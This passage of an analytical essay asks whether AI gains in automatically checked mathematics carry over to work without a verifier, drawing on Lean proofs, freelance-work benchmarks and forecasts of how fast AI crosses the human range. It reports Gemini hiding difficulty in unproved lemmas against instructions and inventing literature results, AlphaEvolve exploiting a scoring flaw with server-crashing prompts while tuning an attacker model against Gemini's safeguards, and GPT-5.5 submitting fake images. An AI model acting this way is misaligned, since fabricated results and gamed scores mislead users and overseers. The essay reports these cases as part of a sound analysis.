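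Its first breakthrough reduced the best bound on the average from a power of the size of the number system to a power of the logarithm of that size. The second showed that the average was finite. The team then tried to find the exact value. The key idea was to replace one difficult equation with two easier ones. Suppose five copies of *x* add up to zero, and let *y* = *x* + *x*. Then *y* + *y* is four copies of *x*, which equals −*x*. Each of these relations links only three elements, as in the case that Davenport and Heilbronn had solved.

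The only outside mathematician was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University. Radar Digital reports that Cogentic worked under his guidance, while 新智元 stresses that he understood the main idea only after the system had finished the proof. Both accounts can be true if Pagano helped choose the goals and left the argument to the system. His largest contribution probably came afterwards, when he turned the idea into a method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents. Cogentic used the method for a new proof of the 1971 theorem, and another scaffold, Aletheia 2, used it to improve the known bound for the prime 7.

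Of the three results, this one fits the generalist view best. Cogentic isn't limited to number theory. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that a week earlier it had produced six papers from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. One gives a way to compute approximately stable strategies for two-player games that cuts the guaranteed error from above 1/3 to 1/5, and another concerns reconstructing a network from its parts. In the Cohen–Lenstra work, Cogentic translated the proof into Lean only after finishing it in ordinary language, so the search relied on language models' judgement, not a verifier. Cogentic is still a hybrid on the narrow form of the third view, because Lean checked the final answer.

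None of the three teams has shown how well its model would have done in a simpler scaffold. Simple loops have done well on other open problems, so Cogentic's reviewers and records may have mattered less than they seem to. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models matter most. In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says the disproof came during an evaluation of an unreleased model.

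In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-checked proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, dates from 1979 and is a simpler relative of P versus NP. Two companies are unlikely to have built equally good specialized systems for one problem at the same moment, so a more natural explanation is that their general models reached the necessary level at about the same time. However, companies choose when to publish, and OpenAI may have had its proof ready for a while before Anthropic's appeared.

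## Whether success with automatic checking carries over to other work

The theorems of late 2026 came from general models, so they are hard to dismiss as the work of narrow programs like AlphaGo. A defender of the specialist view can still argue that it doesn't matter whether the same weights also run a chatbot, because AlphaGo, AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and the models behind the theorems all worked on tasks where a program could recognise success quickly and reliably. On this argument, rapid progress on such tasks is evidence about other tasks with a good verifier, but hardly any evidence about work that lacks one, such as contract law.

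### What a verifier supplies

A verifier rewards successful attempts during training and discards wrong answers afterwards, which makes it worthwhile to try many times. The benefit of many tries depends on how rarely the checker accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

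$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With Lean, *f* is effectively zero, so every accepted proof is correct. If *f* is 1%, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls as problems get harder. It is about 92% when the model succeeds on one attempt in ten, 50% when it succeeds on one in a hundred, and only 9% when it succeeds on one in a thousand. Making more attempts produces more accepted answers but doesn't change the share that are correct. An imperfect checker is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where search depends on it most.

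The checker also has to be fast. A good lawyer can judge a clause, but at ten minutes per draft, reviewing 10,000 drafts would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

The verifier argument is strongest for systems that need a checker while they work, because they are limited to problems it can check. It is weaker for a model that needed a checker only in training, since it may apply what it learned to other tasks. In 2025, general models wrote olympiad proofs in ordinary language, which suggests that this can happen, at least within mathematics.

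### How AlphaProof Nexus fails

AlphaProof Nexus left most of its Erdős problems unsolved, and its failed attempts give some idea of what a strong model produces when it can't pass the verifier. Lean's *sorry* command lets the user skip proving a step. Lean will process a proof with such gaps, but the system doesn't count it as finished.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs from a random sample of the failures. Gemini had often moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one lemma that nearly repeated the theorem, and left that lemma unproved. For example, to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, such an attempt might state without proof that for every even number *n* above 2 there is a prime *p* such that *n* − *p* is also prime. The theorem follows in one line, but the lemma is as hard to prove as the theorem. Gemini continued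 to do this even though the researchers told it not to in the prompt.

On several other problems, Gemini presented lemmas as established results from the mathematical literature instead of proving them. The researchers checked and found that these results were made up.

The system's own raters, also language models, rated these flawed proofs highest, but every attempt in the sample had failed, so there was no complete proof to prefer. Tsoukalas and colleagues also don't say how common each fault was. Still, the system that settled nine open problems also wrote persuasive but unsupported arguments, and Lean kept anyone from mistaking them for proofs. If a contract relied on an invented court ruling, a human reader would have to catch the error.

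Human readers can catch such mistakes, but often only after publication. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, along with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal version.

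### When the score is only a proxy

Many tasks have an automatic score that measures something close to the goal but not the goal itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Google DeepMind, where the researchers wanted a classifier to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their classifiers, called probes, are small networks that read Gemini's internal activity, which takes far less compute than having a second language model read every request.

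The team gave AlphaEvolve an existing design, and it tried about 2,500 others. The score combined two kinds of error on a set of validation examples: attacks that the probe missed and harmless requests that it flagged. The real goal was to catch future attackers, whose requests might look quite different. The team then compared the designs on separate test data, along with one that the researchers had developed themselves:

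| Error on test data | Starting design | AlphaEvolve's final design | Researchers' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Attacks missed over several turns of conversation | 35.9% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by known tricks | 2.4% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

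AlphaEvolve's design improved on the starting one and was about as good as the researchers' own. But the gain was smaller than the team had expected from the scores during the search. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early progress was luck. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers it starts from, and the search favoured designs that happened to get good ones.

This effect can be large. If 2,500 designs all had a true error of 3.5%, and test results typically varied by 0.3 percentage points, the best design would appear to have an error of about 2.5%, but its error would return to 3.5% on new data. The team reduced the noise by training each design several times from different random numbers. Lean doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof stays valid however many failed attempts came before it.

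The score didn't include attacks disguised by known tricks, and AlphaEvolve's design missed nearly five times as many of these as the starting design did. The improvement was enormous for attacks in very long prompts, which the score did include. That improvement may be slightly overstated, since some of the long prompts that guided the search came from data the team otherwise reserved for evaluation.

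The team also had AlphaEvolve improve the instructions for a model that attacks Gemini's safeguards as a test. At first, the scoring program counted a missing reply as a successful attack, and AlphaEvolve exploited this with extremely long prompts that could crash the server. Once the team fixed this, AlphaEvolve raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. Surprises like this were common, so Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a short run, checking measures that the search isn't optimising, and fixing flaws in the scoring before a longer run.

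AlphaEvolve was therefore useful without an exact verifier, but people had to do some of the checking. This supports a mild version of the verifier argument, which is that a hybrid gains less and needs more supervision when its score is a less accurate measure of the goal.

### Freelance work that people judge

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the strict version, because most of the work can't be checked by a program. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's score is the share of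 projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months would be very surprising if general models could improve quickly only where a program checks their answers.

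Better models don't account for all of it. By July, the scaffold included a critic, a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back if it found faults. Claude Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models tested with it, because its output is expensive.

The critic is an imperfect substitute for a verifier. The Center for AI Safety thinks the critic helped turn extra spending into better work, but AI reviewers did badly when the Center tried them as final judges. Reviewers calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. These findings are compatible because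 a critic can improve a draft by finding some of its faults, whereas a final judge has to notice all the serious ones.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee. These models led Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can exaggerate practical ability partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade.

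### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates from November for work done without human help:

| Kind of task | Earlier success | Later success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
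| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | Not given | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increases don't isolate better models from better choices of task.

These results depend more on automatic checking than those of the Remote Labor Index. In an earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified each session as a success or failure, and the analysis included only tasks whose outcomes the company could establish. The November estimates used an updated method, but if it kept this restriction, they leave out much of the work whose success is hard to judge. The September report also found that people had stepped in at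 least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code (25%). Yet code is easier to check, because programmers can test whether it returns the right output and how fast it runs. Automatic checking evidently doesn't guarantee that a task will be easy for AI. The code may have been much harder to write, since it has to work inside a large existing system, and the figures don't adjust for difficulty.

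Researchers' opinions fit the argument better. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement, which no test can score, and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. However, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the early training of the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

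### How far the two kinds of progress moved together

General models improved over roughly the same period at work that can be checked automatically and at work that can't. While they went from gold-medal to perfect scores at the olympiad, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, rose sixteenfold. A forecaster who accepted the strict verifier argument, under which progress in mathematics is irrelevant to a designer or an architect, would have expected much less progress on those projects.

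But AI still performs at very different levels on the two kinds of work. In mathematics and programming contests, it has matched or beaten the best people in the world. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses ordinary professional work as its standard, the best agent still falls short on nearly three in five projects. So a verifier does seem to affect how soon AI reaches the top of the human range, even if AI can make rapid progress without one.

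Developers train each new model on many kinds of work at once, so progress on checkable tasks may not have caused the progress on other work. More computing power, practice with office software or a better scaffold could raise scores on freelance projects even if reinforcement learning on mathematics contributed nothing. Some of the freelance gains may also depend on automatic checks that developers have devised for parts of the work, such as a test that the totals in a spreadsheet agree.

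A company could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises on a large set of mathematical and programming problems with automatic rewards. Lawyers who didn't know which copy was which could then grade contracts written by each. If the extra practice improved the contracts, fast progress in mathematics would be a reason to expect faster progress in law. If it didn't, forecasters would learn more about progress in law from lawyers' grades of successive models than from the models' results in mathematics.

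## How the classification changes the measured speed of progress

AI went from the level of a typical contestant to that of the best in one to four years in competitive programming and one to two years in olympiad mathematics, depending on which systems are counted. Most of the older game programs took decades to make the same progress.

### How long the older specialists took

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks, including these four:

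| Task | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program has a beginner's rating of about 800 | 2006: Rybka's rating passes the highest human rating | About 49 years |
| Go | By 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998: a program can beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 years |
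| Image classification | 2012: AlexNet beats untrained people | 2015: a network beats a trained person | 3 years |

Most of these dates involved a judgement. For the start in chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph from a 1999 book that gives no source. Another unsourced graph puts a program above 1000 as early as 1950. AI Impacts could have set the end at 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. But one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, so AI Impacts used the date when a program first had the higher rating.

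AlphaGo's 2017 victory over Ke Jie raises the same difficulty. AI Impacts accepted the victory because DeepMind revealed a new version of AlphaGo that year, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. The start date for Go is an informed guess because early programs didn't play in tournaments.

The StarCraft dates are weaker. Korzekwa (2020) based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. AlphaStar's opponent seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the end date marks a high professional level of play rather than the level of the best human.

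Image classification is the exception among these specialists, perhaps because its human range is so narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of that range at 81% accuracy, the median for five untrained people who sorted images into categories, and the top at one trained person's error rate of 5.1%. Programs had spent more than 14 years below the untrained level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and requires half that error for "superhuman", which moves the end of the crossing from 2015 to 2017.

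### Two contests under three rules

The olympiad has no beginners, so the table below starts each crossing when a system first performed about as well as a typical contestant. The crossing ends at the first major contest where a system matched or beat every human entrant. A date is marked "firm" if it comes from a contest held under roughly the same rules people faced, and "judgement" if it depends on a choice someone could reasonably dispute.

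| Contest | Systems counted | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Any | July 2024 (judgement) | July 2026 (firm) | 24 months |
| Olympiad mathematics | General models only | July 2025 (firm) | July 2026 (firm) | 12 months |
| Olympiad mathematics | Built for the domain only | July 2024 (judgement) | July 2026 (judgement) | 24 months |
| Competitive programming | Any | December 2021 (judgement) | September 2025 (firm) | 45 months |
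| Competitive programming | General models only | September 2024 (judgement) | September 2025 (firm) | 12 months |
| Competitive programming | Built for the domain only | December 2021 (judgement) | March 2026 (judgement) | 51 months |

In mathematics, choosing 2024 as the date is a judgement, because AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had extra time and people translated the problems for them. The 12-month figure for general models runs from Google's and OpenAI's gold-level scores to RedNote's perfect score. This figure is rough because there is only one olympiad a year.

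The measured speed also depends on the kind of test. Public models did poorly on the olympiad's proofs in 2025, but *MathArena* reports that the best of them outperformed the top 1% of people on the contests it included. If the test were a short-answer contest, general models would have been close to the top of the range a year earlier.

The end date for systems built for mathematics depends on an investor's informal test of AxiomProver. Official results are weaker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that a system Nvidia trained for olympiad problems scored 30 out of 42 in 2026, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. If only official olympiad entries count, specialists have not yet finished the crossing. If the Putnam counts as an equivalent contest, the crossing could be said to have ended with AxiomProver's perfect result in December 2025, after 17 months.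 However, Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved only eight of the 12 problems within the exam time.

In programming, the two crossings start with AlphaCode and o1-preview, which had similar ratings of 1238 and 1258. The general models' crossing ended when OpenAI's entry beat every university team at the ICPC finals, but those teams don't include all of the world's best programmers. If the crossing ended at the AtCoder algorithm final in July 2026 instead, it took 22 months.

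The end date for systems built for programming comes from *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that finished first in three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026. One round was open to everyone, and the other two were for lower-rated contestants. GrandCode is hard to classify because its developers started from a general model, Qwen 3.5, but trained it extensively on contest problems and let it keep training on hard problems during the contest. If it counts as a general model, the specialists' crossing ends later, perhaps with Nvidia's result at the informatics olympiad in August.

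### Starting lower in the range

AI Impacts measured crossings from beginner level, which makes them longer. For general models, the obvious starting point is GPT-4 in March 2023, which had a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI simulated ten contests 100 times each, and that GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which counted as a rating of zero. Its average in the other half must then have been nearly 800. Measured from GPT-4, the general models' crossing in programming took 30 months instead of 12.

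GPT-4's level in mathematics is even less clear. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reproduces its results on the American Mathematics Competitions, the first step towards the US olympiad team. On the AMC 10, for younger students, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, the average score for random guessing, which makes it a beginner. On the harder AMC 12, it scored 60, between the 45th and 66th percentiles, which makes it about average. Counting from March 2023, the crossing took 40 months.

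If any system counts, the crossing in mathematics could have started decades earlier. Chervonyi and colleagues cite work from 1985 on Wu's method, which Sinha and colleagues used to solve half of AlphaGeometry's test problems. A crossing from 1985 to 2026 would last 41 years, almost as long as the one in chess. That seems misleading, because the method handles only geometry and computers in 1985 were far slower than a modern laptop. Even a rule that counts any system therefore requires a judgment about how much of a contest a system must be able to attempt.

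A fair comparison with chess must also start from the same skill level. A source quoted by AI Impacts gives the average player's rating as 1500. If programs' ratings rose steadily from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, they reached 1500 in about 1973 and took another 33 years to pass the best human.

### Why general models seem faster

Some of the difference in measured speed comes from leaving out the early years. AlphaCode reached the level of a typical contestant almost three years before o1-preview did, but counting only general models excludes that period. Similarly, if only chess programs that taught themselves from random play counted, AlphaZero would have crossed the whole range of human skill in less than four hours of training.

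Broad training also tends to give general models much of the skill they need before they enter a field. The measured crossing doesn't include the years spent developing that skill, although those years would matter to someone predicting how soon a completely new kind of AI could do the same.

Money and computing power also affect the measured speed. Suppose a crossing requires 10,000 times as much computing at the end as at the start. It takes 40 years for a system whose developers increase computing tenfold every decade, but less than seven for one whose developers increase it fourfold every year. Measured in calendar years, the second system's progress looks much faster, even if both systems gain equally from each increase in computing.

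The durations suggest that the period matters more than whether a system is a generalist or a specialist. Chess programs took roughly 33 years to go from average to best, while systems built for programming contests took about four. Both groups are specialists, but the later one was nearly eight times as fast. Within the recent period, general models progressed about twice as fast in mathematics as specialists did, and about four times as fast in programming. Two contests are too few to separate the effects of period and class properly, especially since AI companies have worked hard on both tasks.

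### Mixing the estimates

A forecaster who can't decide how to class a hybrid doesn't have to pick one figure. Suppose a new hybrid has just reached the level of an average worker in a field where a program can check the answers. The forecaster wants to know how long it will take to pass the best human, and considers three reference classes:

- **Game programs:** about 30 years, close to the estimate for chess.
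- **Recent systems built for one domain:** about 3 years, the average of the two contests.
- **General models:** about 1 year.

If the forecaster gives these classes probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the expected duration is

$$0.2\times30+0.4\times3+0.4\times1=7.6\ \text{years}$$

Six of those 7.6 years come from the class that the forecaster considers least likely, and no class suggests a duration near 7.6 years. The median is a better summary. It is three years, because there is a 40% chance that the crossing takes about one year and an 80% chance that it takes three or less.

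The two summaries respond differently when the weights change:

| Game programs | Built for one domain | General models | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 18.8 years | 30 years |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 7.6 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 4.5 years | 1 year |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 1.8 years | 1 year |

Between the last two rows, the forecaster moves only 10 percentage points of weight from game programs to recent specialists, but the mean falls by more than half, while the median doesn't change. For a regulator that needs two years to write new rules, the most useful figure is the chance that the crossing takes less than two years. In this simple model, that chance equals the weight on general models.

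The choice of cases within a class can matter as much as the weights. If the forecaster uses image classification instead of chess to represent the older specialists, their duration falls from 30 years to 3. With the original weights, this lowers the mean from 7.6 years to 2.2. Using a single duration for each class also hides a lot of uncertainty, so a more careful forecast would give each class a range.

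### Human scales across many tasks

Another approach is to measure general models on many tasks, so that the result depends less on a single contest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

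A time horizon shows how fast models are improving, but not where they stand between a beginner and the best human. The human times it is based on all come from skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one numerical scale. Their statistical method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is, and it can compare models that never took the same tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* then added people to the scale by treating groups of them as if they were models:

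| Human group | Score | When the best models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist, educated but in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale, general models need almost five years to go from the level of the average human to that of the top performer, compared with 12 months in the contest table. The forecast is a straight line through the scores of leading models. Top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average humans, so each step takes 29 months on that line. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, with a score of 2.81. In competition mathematics, general models matched the best contestants 15 months before the forecast date.

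The human scores are the weakest part of the scale, since most groups have only two to four results. The top-performer score is based on a champion's result on the GeoBench test and a three-time olympiad gold medallist's 90% on a set of hard competition problems. The Lab's 95% interval for the forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't account for uncertainty in that score.

The Lab also had to remove eight of the 38 tests because they were easy for people but hard for AI. With those tests included, average humans scored higher than domain experts. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests that were difficult for AI, so the method gave them high ability scores for doing well. The scale therefore works only for technical and scientific questions, where roughly the same things are hard for people and AI.

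One reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable, so AI can't have overtaken them. The Lab replied that real experts had scored lower than leading models on these particular tests, but that this doesn't mean models can replace them at work. The objection is a good reason not to apply the dates to contract law. The test on the scale closest to contract law covers professional finance, and its human score is the rate at which experts agreed with one another.
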